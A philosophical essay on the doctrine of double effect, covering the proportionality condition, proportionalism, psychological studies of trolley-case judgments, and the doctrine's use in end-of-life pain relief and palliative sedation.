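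This is close to Gury's version, and it handles consent better than weighing harms against benefits does. Suppose two patients have the same disease, and the same operation would give each the same chance of a cure and the same risk of death. One agrees and the other refuses. The surgeon may operate only on the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that consent doesn't fit naturally into a doctor's weighing of harms and benefits. It fits easily into Moschella's condition, because operating on the second patient would violate her right to refuse.

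The drawback of this approach is that the proportionality condition no longer gives much guidance of its own, because we have to consult the rest of morality to apply it.

### Minimising harm and accepting its cost

An act can do far more good than harm and still be wrong because the agent could have done less harm. Uniacke gives the example of a driver whose brakes fail on a hill. He can avoid children on a crossing and oncoming traffic only by swerving towards a pedestrian who has just stepped off the kerb. The doctrine permits him to swerve, though it wouldn't if he were only avoiding a dog. But he must also sound his horn. Doing so doesn't change what he intends or how many people he saves, but failing to do it would be inexcusable.

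The minimisation condition can't require the least harm possible, because an agent can nearly always do less harm by doing nothing. Nor can it require her to try every alternative first. As Walzer argued about the rule that war must be a last resort, there is always another diplomatic note to send. Hurka instead compares each option with the others, taking account of how likely each is to succeed and what will follow if it fails. On his view, an act is disproportionate if it causes significantly more harm than an alternative for an insignificant gain. Nelkin and Rickless include a similar requirement in the principle they defend in *Three Cheers for Double Effect*, which covers a harm only if it is the smallest of those necessary to achieve the good.

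The driver loses nothing by sounding the horn, but in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) Walzer argued that a soldier who foresees harm to civilians must try to reduce it by taking extra risks himself or giving up some military advantage. He bases this duty on rights. In the chapter *War's Means, and the Importance of Fighting Well*, he writes that soldiers who respect the bans on killing and raping civilians "are not acting kindly or gently or magnanimously; they are acting justly."

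Walzer contrasts taking risks to protect civilians with George Orwell's refusal, as a sniper in Spain, to shoot an enemy who was running along a trench holding up his trousers. Orwell was free to shoot, so sparing the man was a kindness. Civilians have done nothing to lose their right to life, so a soldier who takes a risk to protect them is giving them what he owes.

It is harder to say how much risk a soldier must accept to protect civilians, and Walzer offered no formula. Gury had written that we must keep harm from our neighbours when we can do so "without proportionately serious loss to ourselves", which sets only an imprecise limit. A soldier who counted every stranger's life as equal to his own would have to accept a one-in-ten risk of death to prevent a one-in-nine risk to a civilian. Gury clearly asked for less, and Walzer probably did too, but Walzer asked soldiers to accept more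 risk than they would if they only had to avoid aiming at civilians.

### Two thresholds

Non-absolutists can state their version of the doctrine as an inequality. An act that causes harm is proportionate only if

benefit ≥ *k* × harm,

where *k* is larger when the harm is a means than when it is a side effect. In the earlier example of the arms factory, saving a thousand lives could justify fifty deaths as a side effect but not as a means, so *k* is at most 20 for side effects and more than 20 for means. If saving a hundred thousand would be enough, *k* for means is at most 2,000.

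Nobody has fixed either number. The usual verdicts on the switch and footbridge cases imply only that *k* is at most 5 for side effects and more than 5 for means. Writers on war have disagreed even about whether *k* for side effects should be above or below 1. Hurka reports that James Turner Johnson wants a war's total good to exceed its total harm, whereas Douglas Lackey allows a war for a just cause "unless it produces a great deal more harm than good". *k* may also vary with scale, since killing one person to save fifty may not be morally the same as killing a thousand to save fifty thousand.

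Still, the formula is useful because it shows where the two sides disagree. An absolutist says no value of *k* is high enough for certain harms used as a means. A critic who thinks intention is irrelevant says *k* is the same for means and side effects.

### A flood

Suppose a flood will kill fifty people in a town unless an engineer at a dam releases some water. She can open gate A, which will certainly save the town but drown four campers below it. Gate B is smaller and will drown one angler, but one time in ten it releases too little water and the town floods anyway. She could also warn the campers and wait for them to leave before opening gate A. Nobody would then drown below the gate, but one time in five the delay would let the town flood. Or she could jam open a third gate with a bystander's body, which would certainly save the town but crush him to death. None of the people she might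 kill has agreed to die.

| Option | Deaths at the gate | Chance that the town floods | Expected deaths in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open gate A | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Open gate B | 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Warn first | 0 | 1 in 5 | 10 |
| Use the bystander's body | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A consequentialist who counts only expected deaths will use the bystander. An absolutist will refuse, even if every other gate is broken and the town is certain to drown. (An absolutist who accepts the strict account of intention has a difficulty here, because the engineer needs only the man's body in the gate and not his death. Moschella says the same about the footbridge case. She thinks that pushing the man is wrong because it is unfair to force him to serve as an obstacle, not because it is intentional killing.)

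For a non-absolutist, whether the engineer may use the bystander depends on *k* and on the alternatives. Suppose *k* for means is 20. If using him were the only way to save the town, she could do so, since it would save fifty people, which is more than twenty. But because she can give a warning instead, using him saves only ten more people in expectation than the warning would, which is not enough.

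The other options cause deaths only as side effects. Compared with doing nothing, opening gate A saves fifty people and drowns four, and opening gate B saves forty-five and drowns one, so both easily pass. Comparing the options with each other distinguishes them better. Opening gate B instead of warning first drowns one more person and saves five more in expectation. Opening gate A instead of gate B drowns three more and saves another five. So if *k* for side effects is 1, the engineer may open gate A. If it is 2, she may open gate B but not gate A, because she would have to save six more people to justify three more deaths. If it is more than 5, she has to give the warning.

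Anyone who thinks that a passer-by may turn a trolley from five people onto one accepts that *k* is no more than 5, and so should also accept that the engineer may open gate B. They could still hesitate, because the angler is certain to drown, whereas the five extra lives are an average over cases in most of which the town survives either way. Whether that hesitation is justified depends on whether certainty deserves extra weight.

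A warning would spare everyone at the gates, but the minimisation condition doesn't settle whether the engineer must give one. Connell's clause requires an agent to avoid the bad effect only if she can still get the good one, and a warning makes the good one less likely. Walzer's demand doesn't settle it either, because the delay would endanger the townspeople and not the engineer. It would apply if she could reach the campers in time by running down the spillway, with a one-in-a-hundred risk of drowning. She could then open gate A with no delay and no deaths below it, and on Walzer's view it would be wrong to stay in the control room and drown the campers.

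Moschella thinks that saving the larger number is the only sensible choice when we know nothing about the people involved, so her reasoning about the switch case seems to favour gate A. But suppose the dam's owners always release water above the same poor village, because its residents can't afford lawyers. The expected number of deaths might not change, but the choice would now be unfair.

Uniacke stresses that a proportionate act need not be the best one all things considered, so the engineer may be permitted to open either of two gates. The outcome also doesn't necessarily show whether she chose well. Hurka distinguishes objective proportionality, which depends on what actually happens, from subjective proportionality, which depends on the agent's evidence. If gate B fails and the town floods, the angler has died for nothing and the act was objectively disproportionate, though it may have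 been reasonable on her evidence.

### Do other principles do all the work?

Nancy Davis in 1984 and Alison McIntyre in *Doing Away with Double Effect* (2001) argued that the proportionality condition hides the real justifications. On their account, which McIntyre sets out in her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the doctrine, the condition requires only a sufficient reason for causing the harm. When we ask what the reason is in a particular case, we find a more specific principle that justifies the act without the doctrine, such as a person's right to defend herself, a patient's consent to a risky operation, or a soldier's freedom to give his life for his friends.

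On this view, the famous cases have little in common except that each is an exception to the general rule against causing death. An absolute ban on causing death would forbid risky surgery, self-defence and all modern war. Limiting the ban to *intended* death permits them all, which makes them look like applications of one principle. The theologian Bruno Schüller gave a similar account of the history. According to Keenan (1988), he thought Catholic moralists had found the results of a strict ban deplorable and had compromised between the ban and concern for consequences.

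The charge is largely right about what makes these acts permissible. Moschella nearly concedes it in restating the condition, since on her version we decide whether a harm is proportionate by appealing to fairness and other norms. Cataldo replies that the doctrine was meant only as a threshold test for acts with good and bad effects, not as a complete moral theory. McIntyre herself says it is addressed to well-intentioned people "who wonder what they may do to further a good end". A checklist that reminds them to look for the relevant principle could help such people, even if it is not what justifies the act.

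But the charge is weaker when the doctrine forbids an act. Opening gate B and crushing the bystander would each kill one person who hasn't agreed to die, in order to save the same town, and crushing the bystander is more reliable. If the engineer may open the gate but may not crush the bystander, consent and the number of lives saved can't explain why. Moschella says that it is unfair to force someone to be an obstacle, but the angler hasn't consented either. To explain the difference, a principle of fairness would have to give special importance to making use of a person, and it would then closely resemble Quinn's version of the doctrine. A critic can offer a principle that avoids this, such as Kamm's or Scanlon's, or deny that there is a difference. Either way, she needs an argument about means and side effects, which the vagueness of the proportionality condition doesn't supply.

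### Proportionalism

Davis and McIntyre thought the fourth condition had too little content to help determine whether an act is permissible, but some Catholic theologians had concluded in the 1960s that it was the only condition that mattered. Cavanaugh (1995) traces their movement, proportionalism, to an article on double effect that the Jesuit Peter Knauer published in French in 1965. The English version is Knauer (1967), *The Hermeneutic Function of the Principle of Double Effect*. Cavanaugh also connects the movement with theologians' rejection of *Humanae Vitae*, the 1968 encyclical that upheld the Church's ban on contraception.

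Knauer called double effect "the fundamental principle of all morality". He reasoned that whenever we choose one good we give up another, so every act has some bad effect. If the doctrine tells us when we may cause bad effects, it must apply to everything we do. Kaczor sets out how he then reduced its four conditions to one:

1. The act must not be wrong in itself. But whether the act is wrong is what we are trying to find out, so this condition begs the question.
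2. The agent must not intend the harm as an end.
3. The agent must not intend the harm as a means.
4. The agent must have a proportionate reason. If she has one, the harm falls outside what she intends *morally*, even if she intends it psychologically. So conditions 2 and 3 are satisfied whenever condition 4 is.

In Knauer's example, a surgeon amputates a leg to save a patient's life. She intends to remove the leg in the ordinary sense of "intend". But saving a life is a proportionate reason, so in the moral sense she intends only to remove an obstacle to health.

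The whole argument depends on the fourth step, which changes the meaning of "intend". On Knauer's view, we first decide whether the agent has a good enough reason, and that determines what she intends. This makes the backsolving that Delaney warned against part of the definition of intention. On this definition, a terror bomber with a good enough reason would not intend the deaths.

Knauer thought an act disproportionate when it undermines the very good it aims at, in the long run and on the whole, and not simply when it does more harm than good. A student who works so hard without rest that she learns less is acting disproportionately in this sense. Killing in self-defence serves life on this view, but killing for money does not. Kaczor replies that the test still compares effects, because we find out that studying without rest is self-defeating by comparing what the student gains this week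 with what she loses later. Knauer also said that we may tolerate traffic deaths only because abolishing traffic would cause more deaths, through starvation for example, and this is plainly a comparison of numbers.

Most proportionalists went further and made it a duty to act on the comparison. Louis Janssens wrote that we must lessen such evils wherever we can. On this view only the best option is permissible, and in the flood case that seems to require using the bystander's body. Knauer could answer that everyone's life is less secure in a society that uses bystanders this way, but then the bystander's safety depends on whether that prediction is correct.

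Schüller and others who thought like him held, in effect, that the threshold *k* is the same for means and side effects. Schüller accepted that intending a harm differs from foreseeing it, but thought the difference mattered morally only when the harm was another person's sin. When Joseph Boyle argued that someone who intends to kill a fetus sets himself against the good of life, the American Jesuit Richard McCormick answered that this "asserts what is to be proven".

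Proportionalism was attractive partly because it dealt easily with Foot's case of the mother and child. Proportionalists said that the doctor may kill the child because one death is a lesser evil than two. In *Christian Moral Principles*, Germain Grisez complained that many of them went on to justify abortion for other reasons. He also doubted that "lesser evil" has any definite meaning when the goods at stake have no common measure. Edward Vacek replied that we do compare values, since otherwise we couldn't say that people matter more than stones. That is true, but it doesn't show that we can rank goods such as a friendship and a discovery.

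McCormick replied by asking what the traditional doctrine had meant by a proportionate reason if such goods cannot be weighed. Grisez answered in *Christian Moral Principles* that sound moralists had judged what is proportionate by moral standards, not by adding up goods. Kaczor's history supports Grisez's reading of Gury but not of Kelly, who plainly writes about outweighing. Kaczor concludes that proportionalism extended a tendency of the later textbooks, although Knauer and Janssens thought they were recovering Aquinas. McCormick similarly thought Kelly needed only "a few minor analytic moves" to become a proportionalist.

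Pope John Paul II condemned proportionalism in his 1993 encyclical *Veritatis Splendor*, which taught that some acts are always wrong because of what the agent chooses to do, regardless of his further purpose or the consequences. Several theologians replied the next year in *The Splendor of Accuracy*. Proportionalists have often objected to the claim that they let people break absolute rules for a good enough reason. They hold that a rule with exceptions was never absolute. This is a fair correction, but the main disagreement remains, because the encyclical teaches that some rules have no exceptions.

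But the proportionalists were mistaken if they thought that giving up such rules leaves proportion as the only test. Quinn also gave up the rules, yet he still thought that harming people by using them takes more to justify than harming them without using them. To show that the fourth condition absorbs the others, Knauer would have to show that both kinds of harm need equally strong justification, and redefining intention doesn't show that.

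## Do people's moral judgments follow the distinction?

Philosophers usually support the doctrine with cases. Psychologists can test the claim that most people would throw the switch but not push the man, and it is true, at least among the people who take such tests. It is much less clear that people judge the two cases differently *because* one death is a side effect and the other is a means.

### Switch, footbridge and loop

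*A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) reports answers from about 5,000 visitors to a Harvard website. Each visitor read a few short stories and said whether an act was morally permissible. The researchers compared only people's first answers, so that one story could not influence the next. In the switch case, 89% said a passenger may turn the train, while in the footbridge case 11% said a man may shove a stranger off the bridge.

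This large gap doesn't show that people use the doctrine, because the cases differ in other ways. The man on the footbridge has to touch his victim, and he creates a new threat, whereas the passenger redirects an existing one. So Hauser and colleagues wrote two versions of the loop case that differ only in the victim's role. In both, a passer-by can send the train onto a side track, where it will hit something heavy and slow down, giving the five time to escape. In Ned's version the heavy thing is a man, and in Oscar's it is an object with a man standing in front of it. Only Ned needs the train to hit the man. Of those who answered, 56% said that Ned may throw the switch and 72% said that Oscar may.

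The difference is in the direction the doctrine predicts, but it is only 16 points, and a majority approved of stopping the train with a man's body. If they see his death as a means, they accept killing one person as a means to saving five, so their *k* for means in the earlier inequality is at most 5. *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains* (2012) suggests that gaps like this may be small because people can easily see the death of a man in Oscar's position as part of the plan too.

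Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, tested the distinction on more stories. They asked 332 people to rate acts from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). Six pairs of stories differed only in whether a harm was a means or a side effect. People rated harm as a means worse in all six pairs, but in five of them the average difference was half a point or less.

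One of these pairs also lets us compare the effect of the distinction with the effect of pushing. Evan pulls a lever that drops a man in front of a boxcar to stop it. Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar and, as a side effect, drops a man in its new path. People rated Evan's act half a point worse than Dennis's. When Frank pushed the man in front of the boxcar by hand, they rated his act a point worse than Evan's, although both men used the victim as a means.

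### A moral grammar

Both studies also asked people to explain their answers. Hauser and colleagues counted an explanation as sufficient if it named almost any real difference between the two stories, but only 30% of the usable explanations of the switch and footbridge verdicts did so. People who had read moral philosophy did a little better, at 41%. For Ned and Oscar, 3 out of 23 explanations were sufficient. Cushman and colleagues found that 81% of people could explain why they judged a harmful act worse than a harmful omission. Only 32% could explain why they judged harm used as a means worse than harm caused as a side effect, and some said they had pressed the wrong button.

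John Mikhail, a legal scholar and one of Hauser's co-authors, explains this by comparing morality with language. English speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that they know the rules unconsciously, and that part of this knowledge is innate. The philosopher John Rawls had suggested that our sense of justice might be similar. In *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy* (2008), Hauser, Young and Cushman propose that all humans have a moral faculty of this kind.

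In *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011), Mikhail proposes that when we hear about an act, we unconsciously work out its structure. He draws this structure as a tree, with the agent's means and end on the trunk and the side effects on the branches. We then apply rules to it. Some forbid battery (roughly, harmful contact without consent) and homicide. Another is a version of the doctrine, with its requirements about intention, proportion and less harmful alternatives. On this account, we condemn the push because the battery is on the trunk, and accept the switch because it is on a branch.

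The theory would explain why the pattern is uniform. Hauser and colleagues split their sample by age, sex, religion, education and nationality, and every group large enough to test preferred the switch to the push. But people's failure to state a rule shows only that they are not consciously applying one, not which rule, if any, their minds apply.

The unconscious part may also have little to do with morality. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the difference between means and side effects also affects nonmoral judgments, and seems to affect moral judgments through them. If so, people may be good at working out what others are trying to do, and use this skill in moral judgments too. Mikhail's rule would then depend less on a special moral faculty than he supposes.

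The comparison to grammar has another difficulty. Putting a correct sentence next to an incorrect one usually makes the contrast clearer, but when people read about both Ned and Oscar in one session, only 5.8% judged them differently. Hauser and colleagues think the stories were so alike that people repeated their answers. They later wrote to people who had read only one of the two stories and had answered as the doctrine would suggest. About twenty weeks after the first story, a third of the 207 who replied gave a different verdict on the second. This supports their explanation, but another possibility is that people who compare the stories directly see no important difference between them.

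### How much of it is pushing?

Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, varied intention and personal force (using one's own muscles on the victim) separately. According to the British Psychological Society's summary, people judged the agent most harshly when he pushed the victim off the bridge to stop the trolley. They were milder if he knocked the man off by accident while running to a switch, or if he used a switch to send the trolley into the man. Using the victim and applying personal force therefore each seem to matter most when the other is present.

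Results on the loop pair have been inconsistent. Mikhail found 48% approval for the means version and 62% for the side-effect version, which is close to Hauser's result. But Aaron Zimmerman later found 89% approval for both versions, and Joshua May found 77% for both.

Feltz and May (2017), in *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition*, therefore combined 101 studies with 24,058 participants. They measured the effect in standard deviations, which show how large a difference is compared with the normal spread of people's ratings. Their results depend on the design of the studies and on whether the harmful means involved personal contact:

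| Design | With contact | Without contact |
|---|---|---|
| Different people judge each case | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| The same people judge both cases | 0.71 | 0.24 |

Suppose we pick at random one person who judged a side-effect case and another who judged a means case. If the distinction made no difference, the first would be more lenient half the time. If ratings follow a bell curve, this would happen about 76% of the time with an effect of 0.99 and about 61% with an effect of 0.41. Among studies that asked for a yes or no, the odds of approval in cases without contact were 2.18 times as high for side effects as for means, which would raise approval from 50% to about 69%.

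So the distinction has some effect without contact, and Feltz and May think the failed replications were probably too small to detect it. But the estimate of 0.41 is uncertain, with a margin of error that reaches almost to zero. The gap between the switch and footbridge cases is poor evidence for the doctrine because most of it seems to depend on contact.

### Other countries

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed 70,000 responses from a viral website of puzzles about self-driving cars. On average across countries, 81% would sacrifice the one person in the switch case, 72% in the loop case and 51% in the footbridge case. The order was the same in all 42 countries. Support fell 9 percentage points when the victim was used as a means but not pushed, and another 21 when he was pushed.

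The figure of 51% is surprising after Hauser's 11%. Awad and colleagues asked a different question, what the man *should* do, and about a third of their participants were young men with a college education. But their paper also cites evidence that approval of such sacrifices has been rising for decades. Approval also varied widely between countries. It was higher where people can easily make new friends and leave old ones, perhaps because endorsing these sacrifices makes people seem less trustworthy, which matters more where friendships are hard to replace. People's answers may therefore partly reflect how others would judge them.

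Awad and colleagues took the shared order as a sign of basic cognitive processes rather than local norms. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) objects that they gave no evidence for this. The objection is fair, since people everywhere might learn similar norms against violence.

Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, repeated Greene's experiments with 27,502 people in 45 countries. Personal force made a sacrifice less acceptable in Western, Southern and Eastern countries. The effect of combining force and intention was less consistent. In the trolley stories, its Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit an effect than no effect, was over a hundred billion in Western countries, 9.4 in Southern ones and 0.6 in Eastern ones. The Eastern figure slightly favours no effect.

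This main analysis excluded 80.6% of participants, often because they already knew such puzzles. With them included, the evidence became strong in the South but stayed inconclusive in the East. These results leave open whether the doctrine's distinction matters to people everywhere. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, notes that few studies compare cultures directly. In one, indigenous people in a remote valley in Papua were less inclined than Canadians to favour the greater good.

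### The Knobe effect

In all these experiments, the researchers decided which harms were means and which were side effects. In *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), the philosopher Joshua Knobe studied how ordinary people draw that line. He gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories about the chairman of a company. In the first, an employee tells the chairman that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants to make as much money as he can. They start the programme, and it harms the environment. Of those who read this story, 82% said that he harmed the environment intentionally. The second story replaced "harm" with "help", and 77% of its readers said that he did *not* help the environment intentionally.

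The chairman's plan and attitude are the same in both stories. If people call a side effect intentional because it is bad, their classification may follow their moral verdict, whereas the doctrine requires the classification to come first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who diverts a trolley onto a workman to spare a rare wildflower. You might say that he intended the death, but that a person who did the same to save five people only foresaw it. The workman plays the same part in both plans, so your disapproval must have made the difference. Classifying harms this way would make the doctrine look right whether or not it is.

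The defender's best reply is that Knobe asked about the wider notion of intention, which Duff distinguished from acting in order to bring something about, and that the doctrine needs the narrower one. The chairman did not intend the harm in the narrower sense, because he would not think his programme had failed if the environment survived.

Proft, Dieball and Rakoczy, in *What is the cognitive basis of the side-effect effect?*, also doubt that the effect is purely moral. They found that it extends to some norms that only describe what people normally do, and that shifts in "default attitudes" explain it best. The idea seems to be that we expect people to oppose harming the environment, so a man who is indifferent to it seems to lean towards it. Other experimenters have found that people are also more likely to say that the agent *knew* about a bad side effect than about a good one, so the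 effect isn't limited to judgments about intention.

Feltz and May give two reasons to think that the Knobe effect has little influence on the trolley experiments. First, if people saw every bad side effect as intended, they should condemn Oscar as much as Ned, but in the failed replications most people approved of both. Second, several studies found that people call harm less intentional when it is a side effect than when it is a means. Cushman and Young found that people also separate means from side effects where there is nothing to disapprove of, which counts against the objection that people call side effects less intentional because they disapprove of them less. So people can make the distinction without a moral judgment, though a moral judgment sometimes affects how they make it.

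### What the experiments can show about the doctrine

Surveys can't establish whether an act is wrong, and the doctrine could be true even if nobody's judgments followed it. But its defenders often argue that it explains firm common-sense judgments, and this argument is weaker if something else explains them better. The psychologist Joshua Greene thinks a mental alarm explains them better. It reacts to typical violence, which is active, personal and aimed at the victim, so on his view the distinction between intended and foreseen harm is only part of what sets it off.

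A defender can reply that contact merely helps us notice that the agent is using someone. Feltz and May compare this with having our eyes open, which helps us see that an apple is red but is not part of the reason for thinking it red. Their results are compatible with this reply, though it is odd that so many people would need physical contact to notice that Ned is using someone. The distinction may also matter a great deal to some people and not at all to others, which could produce the same average as a small effect in everyone.

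People also don't always endorse the distinctions that affect their judgments. Cushman and colleagues found that many people recognized that physical contact had affected their judgments but were reluctant to accept it as a good moral reason. Someone who learns that contact explains most of her reaction to the footbridge case might therefore want to give that reaction less weight. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) that the order in which professional philosophers read such cases affected which general principles they endorsed afterwards.

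This explains little about judgments of the two bombers, since neither pilot touches anybody. People who condemn the terror bomber more strongly must have some other reason, possibly the one the doctrine gives. But the trolley results may not apply to other real disputes. In a series of euthanasia experiments that Feltz and May describe, people's verdicts depended mostly on whether the patient had asked to die, and not on whether the death was a means or a foreseen side effect.

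## How is the doctrine used in medicine?

Doctors appeal to the doctrine by name, mostly when a patient is dying. Faris, Dewar and colleagues (2021), in *Goods, causes and intentions*, searched a database of medical research and found 627 articles that mention it. About 69% concerned end-of-life care and 11% abortion. They find this odd, because the doctrine fits ordinary treatment just as well. A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic may foresee an allergic reaction without intending it. But doctors may cause rashes on purpose, as allergists do in skin tests, so no special principle is needed to permit an unintended rash. The doctrine is useful only when a doctor may accept an outcome but must not aim at it, and in medicine that outcome has usually been death.

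### Pain relief for the dying

The doctrine is traditionally used in medicine to justify giving dying patients morphine and other opioids. In 1957 Pope Pius XII told a meeting of anaesthetists that doctors may relieve a dying patient's pain with drugs that also shorten life, if nothing else will work. This meets the four conditions, since the drug relieves pain by acting on the nervous system, not by killing the patient, and severe pain in someone who will soon die is a grave enough reason to risk a slightly earlier death.

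The argument assumes that the drugs shorten life, which is mostly untrue of patients close to death. Doctors titrate opioids, starting with a small dose and raising it until the pain eases. In *The use of opioids and sedatives at the end of life* (2003), Nigel Sykes and Andrew Thorns found that patients receive higher doses as they get closer to death, but found no evidence that starting an opioid or raising the dose hastens death. They concluded that doctors don't need the doctrine to justify using these drugs.

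*Effect of Opioids on Survival in Patients with Cancer* (Boland, 2022) describes a common sequence in which a dying patient can no longer swallow tablets, so staff start a syringe driver, a small pump that delivers the drugs under the skin. The patient dies soon afterwards, and the family blames the pump for the death.

The survival data are more mixed than the specialists' consensus. Boland reports 13 studies of patients in their last days or weeks. Some linked higher doses to shorter survival, some to longer survival, and some found no link. The best of them compared patients by daily dose, converted into intravenous morphine. Those on 17 milligrams or less lived for 27 days on average, and those on 20 to 25 milligrams for 12 days. But survival didn't keep falling as the dose rose. Every group above the lowest averaged between 7 and 15 days, although some patients were on hundreds of milligrams.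 If the morphine had been killing patients, those on the largest doses should have died soonest.

Relias Media's *Concerns allayed for hospice patients given opioids* reports that Russell Portenoy and his colleagues also studied hospice patients. They found that survival was related to a patient's opioid dose but not to the percentage by which doctors had changed it. This fits the idea that sicker patients need more opioids.

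The results are more worrying for patients with months or years to live. Boland reports seven studies of such patients, and six linked opioids to shorter survival. Opioids could be the cause, since they affect the immune system and perhaps tumour growth. But more aggressive cancers also tend to hurt more, so patients who have them need more morphine. In a later study of 1,739 adults with advanced cancer, the death rate was 59% higher among those taking opioids. Adjusting for a blood marker of inflammation reduced the difference to 38%. In another study, of 5,770 older Americans with pancreatic cancer, those with opioid prescriptions lived longer (6 months rather than 4). This is weak evidence that opioids help, because patients were counted as opioid users only if they had at least sixty days of prescriptions, and those who died early were less likely to reach that total.

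So the doctrine has little to justify in its most famous medical use, pain relief with opioids. If opioids do shorten some lives, they probably do so slowly, in patients who are not yet dying, and the doctor and patient can weigh that risk as they would the risks of surgery. Under the doctrine, it is still wrong for a doctor to give far more morphine than the pain requires because she wants the patient dead. But constantly citing the doctrine may do harm by suggesting that pain relief kills. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that doctors and families who believe this may leave pain undertreated.

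The usual argument also tends to treat an early death as a mercy that the doctor doesn't intend, but patients may not see it as a mercy. Someone whose pain is under control may want every remaining day, and a doctor's compassion doesn't give her the right to shorten that time. If the patient wants to die sooner, it is doubtful that an earlier death harms him. If it doesn't, a secular version of the doctrine, which concerns harms, would not apply.

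### Sedation until death

When painkillers don't relieve a patient's suffering, doctors may give a sedative, usually midazolam, to lower the patient's consciousness. This is called palliative sedation. The most common reason for it is delirium, followed by pain and breathlessness. Its most extreme form, continuous deep sedation, keeps the patient unconscious until death. Beauverd, Mazzoli and colleagues report in *Palliative sedation* that the share of deaths in Switzerland that followed continuous deep sedation rose from 4.7% in 2001 to 17.5% in 2013, though they suspect that some doctors misunderstood the survey's terms.

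The first question about deep sedation is whether unconsciousness is a means of relieving the patient's distress. When morphine makes a patient drowsy, the drowsiness is a side effect, because the drug would relieve his pain without it. Midazolam, by contrast, relieves distress by making the patient less aware of it. If losing consciousness is a harm that doctors must not intend, deep sedation fails the third condition even if it doesn't shorten the patient's life.

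The ethicist Daniel Sulmasy argues for roughly this conclusion, holding that consciousness is an objective human good and that doctors should never aim at unconsciousness in dying patients. He does accept cautious, gradual sedation in rare cases. Takla, Savulescu and Wilkinson (2020), in *A conscious choice*, reply that the value of consciousness depends at least partly on what it contains. Up to 88% of patients in palliative care become delirious near the end, and a frightened man who no longer recognises his family may lose little by being sedated. They add that we let people choose a general anaesthetic for wisdom tooth removal, even when a local one would be enough.

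The comparison is imperfect because the dental patient wakes up, but Takla and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on it. Defenders of the doctrine already allow surgeons to amputate a leg as a means of saving a patient, and the loss of a leg is permanent too. If a patient may accept that for his own benefit, it is hard to see why he may not accept unconsciousness for his own benefit in his last days. What Takla and colleagues call terminal anaesthesia is a harder case. The doctor takes the patient straight to deep unconsciousness because the patient has asked not to experience dying. Unconsciousness is clearly the aim, and the justification for it rests on the patient's values.

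The second question concerns food and water. Doctors often don't give artificial fluids to a deeply sedated patient, and someone who can't drink will eventually die of dehydration. In 1997 the physician Timothy Quill, the lawyer Rebecca Dresser and the philosopher Dan Brock argued that this makes sedation until death, or terminal sedation, incompatible with the doctrine. Death is at most a possible side effect of high-dose opioids, but in their view it is inevitable with terminal sedation, and doctors withhold treatment "with the intent of hastening death". Most doctors and courts accepted the practice, and the three weren't trying to ban it. They thought its acceptance showed that medical practice doesn't really follow the doctrine.

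One reply is that the doctor makes two decisions. She sedates the patient to relieve his distress, and she separately considers whether fluids would do him any good. A dying person often can't use them, and they may make his breathing worse. She can decide not to prolong his life without aiming to shorten it. We can apply Duff's failure test by asking whether her plan would have failed if the patient had slept on comfortably for three more days. For many doctors the answer is plainly no.

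Another reply is that sedated patients rarely live long enough to die of dehydration. *Survival Outcomes in Palliative Sedation Based on Referring Versus On-Call Physician Prescription*, a study of patients who died in a Spanish hospital in 2019, found a median survival of 25 hours after sedation began, with half of the patients living for between 8 and 48 hours. People usually survive longer than that without fluids, so most of these patients must have died of their illnesses or, conceivably, of the sedative.

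This reply doesn't cover a patient who could have lived for a month. If the doctor sedates him deeply and gives no fluids, dehydration will probably kill him, and she can't say that he was about to die anyway. Beauverd and colleagues therefore recommend continuous deep sedation only for patients expected to live between a few hours and a week. For patients expected to live longer, Quill and colleagues seem to be right that something other than the doctrine must justify the practice, such as the patient's right to refuse fluids. He has that right whatever his intention, even if he refuses them because he wants to die sooner.

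The third question is whether the sedative itself shortens life. Faris and colleagues cite Italian and Japanese studies that followed patients over time and found that it did not. *Propofol for palliative sedation*, a systematic review of studies of one anaesthetic, also reports no statistically significant effect on survival. But doctors sedate the sickest patients, so simple comparisons of survival are unreliable. In the Spanish study, patients lived for a median of 30 hours if their regular doctor had ordered the sedation but 17 hours if the doctor on call had, probably because on-call doctors saw the patients who were deteriorating fastest. A randomised trial would settle the matter, but as the Austrian researchers point out in *Sedation at the end of life*, it would have to leave some people in unbearable distress.

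There is some evidence that sedatives can be dangerous when death is further off. In 2025, researchers led by Gerlach linked common hospice sedatives and antipsychotic drugs to a higher risk of death in people with dementia, according to the U-M Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *Common hospice medications linked to higher risk of death*. They used records of 139,103 nursing-home residents and counted deaths within 180 days, according to Patient Care's *Benzodiazepines, Antipsychotics Linked to Increased Death in Dementia Hospice*. These patients were taking the drugs as ordinary treatment, not undergoing deep sedation, so the study provides little evidence about someone with a day to live.

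### What doctors intend and what the guidance asks

Many doctors admit to intentions that the doctrine forbids. In an American survey cited by Faris and colleagues, 39% of physicians said they had sedated patients with the intention of hastening death. In a Dutch survey they also cite, 17% had done so with that explicit intention, and another 47% with it as a "partial intention". The true figures may be higher, since doctors have legal reasons to deny such intentions. But a doctor who is merely relieved when a suffering patient dies might tick "partial intention" without having aimed at the death.

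Faris and colleagues conclude that the doctrine doesn't apply to palliative sedation, partly because doctors' intentions are so mixed. They seem to treat acts that fail the doctrine's test as acts it doesn't cover. If a doctor sedates a patient in order to kill him, the doctrine applies and forbids what she does. Their better point is that doctors may recite the doctrine to avoid examining their own intentions.

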